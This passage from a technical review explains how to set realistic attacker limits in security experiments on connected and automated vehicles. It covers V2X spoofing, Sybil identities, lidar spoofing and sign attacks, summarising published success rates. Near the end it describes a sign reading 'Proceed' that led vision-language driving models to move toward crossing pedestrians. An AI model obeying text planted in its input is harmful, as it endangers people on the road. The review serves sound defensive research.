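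In closed-loop tests, where the car follows the planned path and the model's next input reflects the result, path attacks on the same model succeeded in 72% of runs. This is about twice the open-loop rate, but the tests define success differently, so the difference does not show that the closed loop doubled the danger. The open-loop test counts a case as a success if any of many corrupted instructions makes the planned path sufficiently worse. The closed-loop test uses one random corruption at each step and counts a run as a success if the car strays far enough for long enough. Neither attack searched for collisions, so the collision rates do not show how many collisions an attacker could cause by aiming for them.

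### Congestion at a connected traffic signal

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, chose delay as the goal. They attacked I-SIG, a signal controller sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that reads the status messages of approaching cars and sets the green times to minimise total delay. I-SIG uses conventional optimisation with no trained model, so there is no model-level error to report, and *L* is the total delay itself.

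The attacker has one vehicle with valid credentials, perhaps parked at a nearby petrol station, and can falsify only its speed and position. The attacker knows the control algorithm and the layout of the junction, and receives the same messages as the controller. The attacker can therefore run a copy of the controller's software on a laptop to predict the effect of each false message. One type of false message gives the car an invented arrival time, from 0 to 130 seconds, in one of eight traffic streams, which makes 1,048 options. Testing them all on a laptop takes about eight minutes, but the attacker has about five seconds before the next signal plan, so the simulated attacker tries only the most promising ones.

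The controller plans two stages ahead by default because roadside computers are too slow to plan further. Each stream gets only one green phase in the plan, which has to serve every car expected. A single false report of a car that will arrive very late therefore keeps the light green while everyone else waits. Planning five stages ahead mostly removes this weakness, since the late car can wait for a second green phase.

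The controller has another weakness while fewer than 95% of vehicles have radios. It has to estimate how many cars without radios are waiting, and it does this by assuming that the queue in each lane reaches back to the last stationary car that reports its position, with 6.56 metres per vehicle. A false report of a car stopped 200 metres from an empty junction would therefore add about 30 nonexistent vehicles to the estimated queue.

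To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues filmed a real junction for an hour, counted the traffic and reproduced it in the commercial simulator VISSIM. They ran each configuration for three simulated hours, with the attacker active throughout.

| Share of vehicles with radios | Added delay, two-stage planning | Added delay, five-stage planning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
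| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

Queues in the left-turn lanes caused the largest delays when they grew long enough to block the lanes beside them. In one run, about 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

Measuring delay over a different period changes the conclusion. Chen and colleagues first tested the attacks on single signal plans at a generic junction. With 75% of vehicles equipped, the best attack added 60% to the delay under two-stage planning and 34% under five-stage planning, so five stages looked safer. Over an hour, five-stage planning was much worse, because the controller could postpone the same cars again and again. A goal of increasing delay therefore needs to specify the period and the vehicles affected.

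Chen and colleagues also calculate that the attack makes traffic 23.4% worse than it would be without I-SIG. This comparison is rough because it combines a 26.6% reduction in delay from road tests with a 68.1% increase from the single-plan simulations (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234). Shen, Wan and colleagues later used roadside sensors, which the attacker does not control, to look for such false reports (*Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*).

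### Needless stops, tracking, evasion and exclusion

Besides crashes, *Application level attacks on Connected Vehicle Protocols*, by Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, considers an insider who reports a nonexistent obstacle to make a platoon slow, stop or change lane, and attacks that delay emergency vehicles. The paper measures the effect on traffic as throughput and the effect on safety as the average separation between cars. To measure needless stopping, an experimenter could count and time the stops, then subtract the figures for an identical run without the attack. An average delay over all vehicles would be a poor measure of attacks on emergency vehicles, because a two-minute delay to one ambulance would hardly change it.

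An attacker who wants to track a person can do so without sending anything, by recording status messages and trying to link the pseudonyms that belong to one car. Success can be measured by the share of a journey that the attacker reconstructs correctly and by the longest stretch tracked without a break. The result needs to be compared with guessing. If ten similar cars change pseudonyms in the same place at the same time, a random guess links a given car correctly 10% of the time, so a success rate of 12% would be barely better than guessing.

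Evading a detector is rarely a sufficient goal. The attacker with the constant 290-metre offset could evade almost any detector by shrinking the offset to a centimetre, but the false position would be harmless. It is better to make evasion a limit on *A* and use *L* to measure the harm. For example, the attacker might look for the false positions that cause the most unnecessary braking while the detector flags no more than 5% of the messages. The experimenter should also specify whether the limit applies to each message or to the whole drive. If each message has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, at least one alarm is almost certain after 100 messages.

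In badmouthing, the attacker wants the detector to raise an alarm about an honest vehicle, so a missed detection does not help the attacker. The relevant measures are the share of accused honest vehicles that lose their credentials, how long this takes, and how many accusers it requires, all compared with wrongful exclusions when nobody is attacking. A detector tuned to catch every liar may do worse on these measures, because an operator who acts on weak evidence is easier to trick into excluding an honest vehicle.

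## Setting limits on an attacker who sends false messages

In the optimisation formula, *A* is the set of attacks the attacker may choose from. If the attacker is described only as someone who "can send false messages", *A* has almost no limits, and a search will find attacks that nobody could carry out, such as one car that impersonates a thousand others. A usable description sets at least six limits. The table gives example values for the owner of an enrolled car who wants the car behind to brake for no reason.

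| Limit | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Which values the attacker can change | Position, speed and acceleration, but not vehicle size |
| Amount | How far a value may be from the truth | Position up to 5 m, speed up to 3 m/s |
| Rate | Messages per second, and the share that are false | 10 a second, all false |
| Place | Where the transmitter is and how far it reaches | In the attacker's moving car, 300 m |
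| Duration | How long the attack lasts | 30 seconds |
| Identities | How many certificates the attacker uses at once | One |

The limits affect one another. For example, an attacker who can change only the reported position cannot move it far before it no longer matches the reported speed.

### Fields the attacker controls

How an attacker became an insider largely determines which message fields they can change. A driver who tampers with one sensor controls the fields that depend on it, while someone who replaces the message software can write anything in any field.

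Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications*, studied an attacker who controls some fields of a car's status messages and wants to trigger false warnings in other cars. Their detector flags values outside fixed ranges, such as a speed above 42 m/s or an acceleration above 10.12 m/s². It then recalculates these quantities from other fields. If the reported speed falls from 15.0 to 14.8 m/s in 0.1 seconds, the acceleration should be about −2 m/s². A reported acceleration of −6 m/s² is off by 4 m/s², and the detector flags the message if that exceeds a chosen threshold. Other equations relate speed and acceleration to the distance between successive positions.

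To see what ordinary cars send, Andrade Salazar and colleagues ran the range checks on 22,532,601 messages from field trials in four parts of the United States. Many messages were wrong without any attack. In Tampa, 99.8% of messages gave a negative elevation, and in Wyoming 38% gave a positioning uncertainty above the 2.6-metre limit. A detector therefore has to accept some error from ordinary cars, and an attacker can hide false values within the error it accepts.

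The researchers simulated the attacks on far less data, 545 messages from one car in Ann Arbor, which is about 55 seconds of driving at the standard ten messages a second. They put the overall detection rate at roughly 85% to 95%, but it varied with the attack. For false emergency-braking warnings, detection rose from 80% when the attacker reported −4 m/s² to 97% at −13 m/s². Braking of −3.92 m/s² is enough to trigger the warning, so a careful attacker would report braking barely stronger than that, which the detector misses most often. The detector also flagged about 20% of honest messages in this test, or about two a second from every honest car. For false warnings at intersections, it caught at least 85% of attacks and flagged 2% or 3% of honest messages.

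In the left-turn test, the detector most easily caught an attacker who controlled only acceleration, followed by one who controlled only speed. An attacker who controlled both was the hardest to catch. Andrade Salazar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who changes every field consistently would escape detection. Their attacker model includes a hijacked V2X transmitter, which could make this possible, but they tested only partial control. The 85% to 95% range therefore applies to an attacker who has tampered with a sensor or two, not to one who has replaced the message software.

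### How far a false position can drift

Suppose a check tolerates a mismatch of 0.5 m/s between a car's reported speed and the speed implied by its successive positions. The attacker reports the true speed but moves each reported position a little further from the true one. At ten messages a second, the extra shift is only 5 cm per message, which is well within ordinary satellite-positioning error. The shifts add up:

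> position error = tolerated mismatch × time = 0.5 m/s × 10 s = 5 m

Five metres is about the length of a car and more than the width of a lane. A stricter tolerance would slow the drift but would also flag more honest cars. For example, a speed sensor that reads 1% too high produces a constant mismatch of 0.3 m/s at a motorway speed of 30 m/s.

A check over a longer period could reveal the drift by adding up the distance implied by the reported speeds and comparing it with the distance between the first and last positions. Random positioning errors mostly don't accumulate, so a limit of 3 metres would catch this attacker after six seconds. But the car with the faulty speed sensor would reach that limit after ten seconds, so the check must cover less than ten seconds.

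A sideways drift would also put the car in the wrong lane on a map, or off the road. At 20 m/s, the direction of its reported movement would differ from its reported heading by a small but persistent 1.4 degrees. A receiver with a clear view could compare the reported position with its own radar or camera, and other cars might report the real car in their shared-perception messages.

Checking messages for consistency loses most of its effect if the attacker also controls the reported speed and acceleration. Suppose the real car continues at a steady 20 m/s while its messages describe a car braking at 4 m/s². After three seconds the reported position is 18 metres behind the true one, but every field agrees with the others. The attacker must still report physically possible motion, so the imaginary car cannot brake harder than tyres allow or jump to another street. Within those limits, a receiver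 needs evidence from outside the messages to detect the false reports.

These checks also need earlier messages from the same vehicle. A car that changes its pseudonym looks like a new vehicle, so its first message can contain a false position without contradicting an earlier one. A receiver may still flag a car as suspicious if it first appears in the middle of a road.

### How many vehicles one attacker can imitate

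The designers of the credential system choose how many certificates are valid at the same time, and this number sets an upper limit on the size of a Sybil attack.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) explains why the US system gives each car several certificates that are valid at the same time. An earlier trial used certificates that were each valid for a different five-minute period. A car would need 105,120 of them a year, and most would expire unused because the average car spends less than an hour a day commuting. Storing a three-year supply would cost too much. The designers instead recommend at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week. This saves storage and gives reasonable privacy, but it lets a single compromised car pose as 20 cars and send 200 messages a second, at ten for each identity.

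The US system issues each device only one set of certificates per period. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) warns that if several authorities issue certificates independently, a car could request a set from each. With three authorities and 20 certificates per set, it could hold 60 certificates instead of 20. If receivers ignore a single hazard report but believe several, an attacker could use the extra identities to report the same false hazard repeatedly. One remedy is to issue certificates whose lifetimes do not overlap and to sign messages in secure hardware that uses only one certificate at a time. *SECMACE* (2017) proposes a credential system that prevents such Sybil attacks without relying on trusted hardware.

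Some simulations set the number of identities without basing it on a credential system. In *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026), 10% to 20% of vehicles are malicious, and each creates between one and ten false vehicles using identities stolen from others. If 40 of 200 vehicles were malicious and each created an average of 5.5 false ones, there would be 220 false vehicles and 160 honest ones. If 16 of 160 vehicles were malicious, the same average would give 88 false vehicles and 144 honest ones. A detector that relies on an honest majority could work in the second case and fail in the first.

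### Where the radio is and how long it stays in range

However many identities an attacker uses, each radio is in only one place at a time. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) explicitly assumes in its attacker model that all of an attacker's false vehicles transmit from the same radio chip. Twenty false cars queued 7 metres apart would appear to occupy 133 metres of road, but all their signals would come from one point.

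A single receiver may not be able to tell how far away a transmitter is. Andrade Salazar and colleagues point out that an attacker can change the transmission power to imitate a nearer or more distant car. Several receivers in different places would have a better chance, because changing the power affects all their measurements together, but the differences between those measurements still depend on the transmitter's location. An attacker who has extracted the keys could get around this by putting them in several radios, so the limit on the attacker's location should specify the number of radios as well as the number of certificates.

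Some attacks also require the attacker's car to be in a particular position. In a simulation by Abdo and colleagues, the attacker drives between two platoons that are too far apart to communicate and relays messages between them. The rear platoon's distance sensor detects the attacker's car, and the software misidentifies it as the last member of the front platoon. The rear platoon then speeds up to close a gap that is much larger than it appears. Sending the same messages from a laptop beside the road would not work, because the sensor would detect no car ahead.

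The attack can last until receivers learn that the attacker's certificates are no longer valid. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* notes that a car may enter and leave an attacker's radio range before this information arrives. Two cars that approach each other at 30 m/s, with a range of 300 metres, can communicate for only ten seconds, but that is long enough for the 5-metre drift in the earlier example.

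### False satellite signals

An attacker can also make a car send false positions without changing its software or keys. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals, and an attacker who broadcasts imitation signals can make the result wrong. *Smart Car Privacy* describes this attack, GPS spoofing, as a way to mislead vehicles about their own location. The car then signs the wrong position and broadcasts it as usual.

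An attacker model should list imitating satellite signals as a separate capability because its limits are different. The attacker needs no certificate and can affect every car that receives the imitation signals. The attacker controls the position each car calculates, and perhaps the time or a speed calculated from the signals, but not the wheel sensors or accelerometers. A detector that compares message fields is therefore more likely to catch this attacker than one who has replaced the message software.

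Comparing cars' reported positions with each other may not help. If the false signals shift the reported position of every car on a street 40 metres east, the distances between those positions remain correct. A roadside unit whose exact position the operator has measured could detect the shift, as could a car that compares its camera images with a detailed map.

An experiment should record the sender in this case as a victim. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with a car whose sensors an attacker has blinded from a distance. The car fails to report objects that its sensors should have detected, so a misbehaviour detector may accuse it, with the same result as badmouthing.

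### False objects in shared-perception data

Because a shared-perception message describes other road users, an attacker can report twenty ghost vehicles while using one certificate and giving its own position truthfully. The limit on identities does not prevent this, so the experimenter also has to limit the number of false objects and their distance from the attacker.

Ansari and colleagues assume that the attacker can set every part of a shared-perception message to any value. They identify 16 attacks and rate two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. In one attack, a car whose sensors reach 100 metres reports a range of 200 metres and an object at 190 metres. A receiver cannot disprove this on its own. Ansari and colleagues suggest listing a car's sensing abilities in its certificate and comparing reports from cars that can see the same area. But to save radio capacity, the European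 rules let cars leave out objects that others have already reported, which removes some of the evidence for these comparisons.

Many research systems share more than lists of objects. Some send raw lidar points, and others send feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network calculates from the lidar data before it identifies objects. The receiving car combines this data with its own. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023, presented at USENIX Security 2024), Zhang, Jin and colleagues attacked the sharing of object lists, raw points and feature maps in simulated traffic with three to five connected cars, one of them malicious.

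| Shared data | Success in adding a ghost vehicle | Success in removing a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Attempts to remove an object from object lists almost always fail because an honest car that sees the object still reports it. The standardised European message is such a list, so an attacker model for it should not assume that a sender can delete objects that others can see. The success rates for ghosts are somewhat generous because any overlap between the detected object and the intended location counted as a success.

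Zhang and colleagues set strict limits on timing and physics. The lidar produces a new frame every 0.1 seconds, and the attacker cannot use the other cars' data from the frame under attack, so the attacker prepares the false data one frame early and adjusts it when the next frame arrives. False lidar points must also lie along the sensor's real laser beams, with one point per beam. When the researchers allowed only one round of optimisation per frame, success with feature maps fell by 63% for ghosts and 48% for removals. Starting from a prepared false object recovered most of the loss for ghosts.

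The paper's detector makes each car share a map of the areas it sees as free or occupied, then looks for contradictions between the maps. The paper reports that this caught 91.5% of attacks with 3% false positives, although the results it lists for individual attacks range from 81% to 84%. The detector works only if an honest car can see the area in question. Adding a second attacker increased the attacks' success by only 2% to 5%, but made detection harder because fewer honest cars were left to compare.

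*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) sets a much tighter limit on how much the attacker can falsify. The attacker makes a real car appear up to 0.5 metres from its true position in each frame, but does not add or remove cars. Such a small shift can still mislead prediction software, because over a short time it looks like fast movement. A car that seems to move 0.5 metres sideways in 0.2 seconds has an apparent sideways speed of 2.5 m/s. Software that projected this speed forward would place the car in the next lane in less than 1.5 seconds. In the experiments, false data over three frames caused a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which led to an average prediction error of roughly 3 to 5 metres.

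They then tested the attack in a closed-loop simulation. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked on a clear road because a car in the next lane seemed to be moving over. In 10 other runs, the attacker made a stopped car appear to be out of the victim's way. The victim braked late in 4 of them, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

Existing detectors, including the one from 2023, caught at most about 13% of these small shifts. A car shown half a metre from its true position still overlaps most of the area that honest cars detect as occupied. Zhang, Zhang and Mao built a detector that checks only the data around objects that could affect the victim's path. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated data, but only about half in recordings from real vehicles.

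The new detector relies heavily on the attacker multiplying the false feature values, usually by two or three, so that they outweigh the honest cars' data. In tests on single frames of simulated data, detection fell to between 9% and 15% when the attacker skipped this step. The attack then succeeded in 42% to 68% of cases, compared with 75% to 94% for the full version. An adaptive attacker might well accept the lower success rate to avoid detection.

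### Sending rate and tests on real radios

An attacker can also do harm by sending too many messages, whether or not their content is false. If 500 messages arrive each second and the receiver can process only 400, the backlog grows by 100 a second and genuine warnings are delayed.

Tine, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of Protocol-Compliant Denial-of-Service Attacks*, tested message flooding on a closed track with commercial V2X units. One car drove towards a stationary car that sent ten status messages a second. The moving car's software was supposed to warn its driver when the time to collision fell below three seconds. Without an attack, 99.2% of the messages arrived, with an average delay of 35 milliseconds. A flood of 500 additional messages a second reduced delivery to 67.3% and delayed the warning. At 1,000 a second, delivery fell to 41.5% and the warning never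 came. A five-minute flood of nearly empty data packets reduced delivery further, to 12.4%.

The extra messages resembled status messages but reached the receiver through its ordinary internet-protocol connection, not the radio channel for signed safety messages. The test therefore shows that unrelated traffic can overload the computer that runs the warning software, but not that one car could send 1,000 signed status messages a second or that the safety channel would carry them.

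Other limits have less support from live radio tests. Andrade Salazar and colleagues used messages that real cars had sent, but added the attacks afterwards on a computer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues recorded lidar and radio data from three cars at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and inserted false data into the recordings, so no attacker had to deliver it by radio to a moving car within a tenth of a second. In their tests, Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped for a ghost vehicle in one scenario and reported a collision with a removed vehicle in another.

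## Setting limits on an attacker who acts on sensors or the road

Geometry and optics limit an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign or points a laser at a passing car. This attacker has no certificate, message fields or sending rate for an experimenter to restrict. The sticker has a particular size and position, the light changes during the day, and the car is close enough to see the sticker for only a few seconds. The attacker also has to decide most things in advance. A printed pattern stays the same while the car's distance and viewing angle change, whereas an insider can adjust a false message ten times a second.

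Most research on attacking self-driving cars assumes an attacker who acts on sensors or the road. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on the security of these cars' AI components. Of the attacks it found, 63% changed something in the car's surroundings and 28% sent signals such as laser light to a sensor. Only 11% needed access to the car's software or the model's training. Half of all the attacks changed how a surface looks, for example with a sticker on a sign or a pattern on the road.

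### Size, distance, angle and light

The size of a printed pattern is hard to interpret without its distance from the camera. In images 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 cm across is about 25 pixels wide at 50 metres and 125 at 10 metres. A 5 cm stripe on the sign is less than 2 pixels wide at 50 metres, so a pattern of such stripes may have no effect until the car is close. By then, the detector may already have found the sign.

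*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) gives most of the figures a reader needs. Its attacker puts a pattern on the advertising panel of a bus shelter so that a driving model overlooks a pedestrian. The car approaches at 30 km/h, the pattern becomes visible at about 30 metres, and 10 metres from the crossing it fills 5% to 7% of the image's width. If both distances are to the crossing, the car covers the 20 metres between them in 2.4 seconds, during which a camera that takes 20 images a second would take 48. The pattern's resolution is 512 by 512 pixels, but this doesn't determine its physical size, because the attacker could print the same image file at different sizes.

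A pattern also works only from some directions. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 6,000 simulated images to design a camouflage for vehicles. The simulated camera is 5 or 10 metres from the vehicle, in one of eight compass directions, and tilted by 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees. None of these tilts matches the almost horizontal view from a windscreen camera in a car following 10 metres behind.

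Cameras see the road surface at a very shallow angle. If the camera in the stop-sign example is 1.4 metres above the ground, a marking 5 metres long that starts 20 metres ahead fills only about 23 rows of the image. An upright board 5 metres tall at the same distance would fill more than 400. A road pattern therefore has to be long, and a car in front can hide it. Shen and colleagues list two papers on attacking lane detection with patterns on the road. One tested the effect on driving in simulation, and the other tested it on a real car whose driving software controlled only the steering.

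Shen and colleagues simulated three published stop-sign attacks at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, at sunrise, noon and sunset, and in sun, cloud and rain. Two of the attacks did not make the car cross the stop line in any of the 45 combinations. The third did so only at 10 mph, although it hid the sign in more than 90% of the images taken within 10 metres. As in the tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the tracking software still had the sign in memory. An attacker model should therefore specify how many consecutive images the attack has to spoil, and at what distances. Shen and colleagues also compared the simulator with 20 real drives past one of the altered signs. The detection results had an average correlation of 0.75, which supports using the simulator for this type of attack.

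### Why a limit on pixel change does not describe a sticker

Many papers on image recognition instead limit the attacker by capping how much each pixel may change. Bouzidi and colleagues, for example, allowed changes of up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 in their digital attack on driving planners. Under this cap, the attacker can alter every pixel, including those showing the sky and other cars, which in practice requires access to the camera's data. The cap also rules out a black sticker on white lettering, which costs almost nothing but changes some pixels by 200 or more.

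The cap is usually meant to keep people from noticing the change. That matters less on a road, where drivers pass stickers and graffiti every day. A change of 8 is also so small that a printer's colour errors or the camera's noise could wipe it out.

A more realistic description fixes the region the attacker can cover and lets the colours inside it change freely. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of misleading signs, write this as:

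> attacked image = (1 − *m*) × original image + *m* × pattern

The mask *m* is 1 where the sign appears and 0 everywhere else, so the rest of the scene does not change. A single pattern must also work on several images of the scene, because the attacker does not know which image the camera will take. In the optimisation formula, the attack *a* is then one printed object, and distance, angle and light are part of the situation *s*.

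### Published sign attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early successful attack on the sign recognition in a commercial car. Most later papers tested only research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not say which car gave which result, only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

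The assumed attacker can put stickers on a sign but knows nothing about the car's model. The attacker therefore designs the stickers using a public detector and hopes they also work on the car. The researchers used two public detectors, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

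Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, two worked in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacker could not inspect. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, but the one with the lowest, 18.9%, succeeded against one car in every run with one of its two patterns. Both successful combinations were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and that car still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

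Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

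With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the car at every moment when it could detect the sign. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If the car has *n* independent chances and the attack works with probability *p* at each, the success rates are:

> hiding a real sign: *p*ⁿ
>
> showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once and has 20 chances to detect it, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time on each chance succeeds in 12% of approaches. A false sign with a 10% chance of being detected each time succeeds in 88%. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated earlier results for a car with this memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

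Memory does not explain all the failures, however. None of the six attack patterns worked on one car that did not remember signs, and the only car that any attack fooled did remember them. The cars' models may differ too much from the public detectors for the attacks to transfer. The low speed probably helped the cars too, by giving them many more chances to detect the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

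The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

### How many lidar points a laser can change

A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates the distance to an object from the time each echo takes to return. An attacker can add false points or replace real ones by sending pulses that the sensor mistakes for echoes. The main limits are the number of points, the angle they cover and how precisely the attacker can place them.

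Two early papers that used the Velodyne VLP-16 sensor set these limits low. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) produced false points across 8 degrees, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) assumed at most 200 points. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so these attackers depended on detectors that accept much sparser objects. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) built a better laser device and placed more than 6,000 false points across 80 degrees on the same sensor, enough to imitate a whole car.

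The study covered nine lidar models and measured both kinds of attack on seven of them. The removal figures in the table are for an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the sensor's timing.

| Sensor | Relevant feature | False points placed | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
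| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 19,200 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

An attacker who can inject many points may not be able to control where they appear. The attacker could choose the position of each point only on the VLP-16, with an error of about 10 cm within a frame and a shift of the whole pattern by about 35 cm between frames. The VLP-32c fires two pulses together, so a false pulse creates two points at the same distance.

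Many newer sensors vary the time between pulses to avoid interference from other lidars. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, and the pulse has to go out and back, so a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres. That is about the typical error on the Helios, and on the Horizon the error can reach 45 metres. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues calculated how random timing would affect a ghost car. Five detectors trained on the same data accepted the ghost in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but in only 16% to 34% on average with it. Training data mattered just as much, since one detector trained on a different dataset, nuScenes, accepted the ghost every time at every level of randomness.

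The XT32 sends its pulses in pairs and uses the gap between them as a fingerprint to recognise its own echoes. This blocked all but about 100 false points, but 100 points were nearly always enough to create a ghost, and the fingerprint lowered the success rate of ghosts by only 3% on average. The Ouster's figures are low because the researchers had no suitable laser for its unusual wavelength, so an attacker with better equipment might do much more.

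Removing an object requires less precision. The attacker sends pulses faster than the lidar does, so nearly every measurement in that direction gets a random distance, between 0 and 150 metres at the rate used in the experiment. Randomising the lidar's pulse timing does not prevent this, and in an outdoor test five cars disappeared from a detector's output for more than ten seconds. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) still ranks this among the most effective lidar attacks. Software may be able to recognise the random pattern as an attack, but the points no longer contain the shape of the scene, so the car would still need to use another sensor or slow down.

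### Lidar attacks on a moving car

The 2023 tests covered distances up to 10 metres and did not include a moving car. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a lidar on the roof of a car driving at up to 60 km/h. The assumed attacker stands beside a straight, flat road and knows how high the lidar is. The attacker's device locates the lidar by the infrared light the lidar emits and turns to follow it. Aiming is difficult because an error of one degree shifts the beam by 1.7 metres at 100 metres.

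The attack was meant to hide a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane, and it began when the car was about 110 metres away. The car made four runs at each of six speeds. For the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, the attacker also needed to know roughly when the lidar was scanning the pedestrian, to concentrate the pulses on that moment. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian.

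| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack at 60 km/h | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

Speed made little difference. At 20 to 30 metres, the attack on the Horizon succeeded in 97% of measurements at 10 km/h and in 96% at 60 km/h.

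The results for the AT128 are weaker than they appear. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% success rate there shows no effect. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. However, the paper gives a braking distance of 20 metres from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so a car that first detects the pedestrian at 40 metres has 1.2 seconds before it must brake, which may be enough to react. The attack on the Horizon, however, hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was too close to stop.

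A person drove the car in these tests. In separate tests, the open-source driving software Autoware controlled a small vehicle with a VLP-32c, a lidar that has neither random timing nor a fingerprint. At 5 km/h the vehicle hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a ghost wall. Autoware found objects by grouping nearby points, not with a trained detector. The tests show that a laser can make a vehicle crash at walking pace, but not that a vehicle using a modern learned system would crash at 60 km/h. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists further conditions for such a collision, including that the car relies mainly on its lidar when combining sensor data and that the attack has no long gaps.

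Some attackers need neither a laser nor a clear view of the sensor. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to mislead a lidar, but tested them only at low speed, in clear, dry weather and on one family of spinning sensors. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers malicious software already inside the lidar that an outside signal activates. This attacker need not keep a beam on a moving car but needs prior access to the sensor or its supply chain, so an attacker model should treat these two requirements separately.

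### Misleading text for models that can read

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and written instructions and answers in text. An attacker can try to give such a model orders by writing them on a sign. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can place a sign in the camera's view but cannot touch the car or its software. The attacker can test signs on the same model beforehand and knows the instructions the car's software gives the model, but not the model's internal parameters. Knowing the instructions is a strong assumption if the manufacturer keeps them secret.

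In the driving test, a car is stopped at a crossing while pedestrians walk in front of it. The correct answer is to brake, but the attacker wants the car to go. A sign reading "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and worked in another, so the search varied both the words and the colours.

On images the search had not used, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 82% of cases with the sign and 2% without it. For a smaller open model, InternVL2.5, the figures were 51% and 33%, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

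These driving results come from still images into which the researchers digitally inserted the sign. Their closed-loop simulation covered only a drone choosing where to land. They also put printed signs in front of a small robot car, whose model chose between commands such as "continue" and "stop", and reported that the attack succeeded at least 87% of the time. They did not test whether a full-size car in traffic would obey such a sign.

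Inserting an attack digitally may be less of a problem for text than for finely detailed patterns. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which digitally added text had much the same effect as handwritten text in real scenes. The misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average, but the benchmark did not involve driving.

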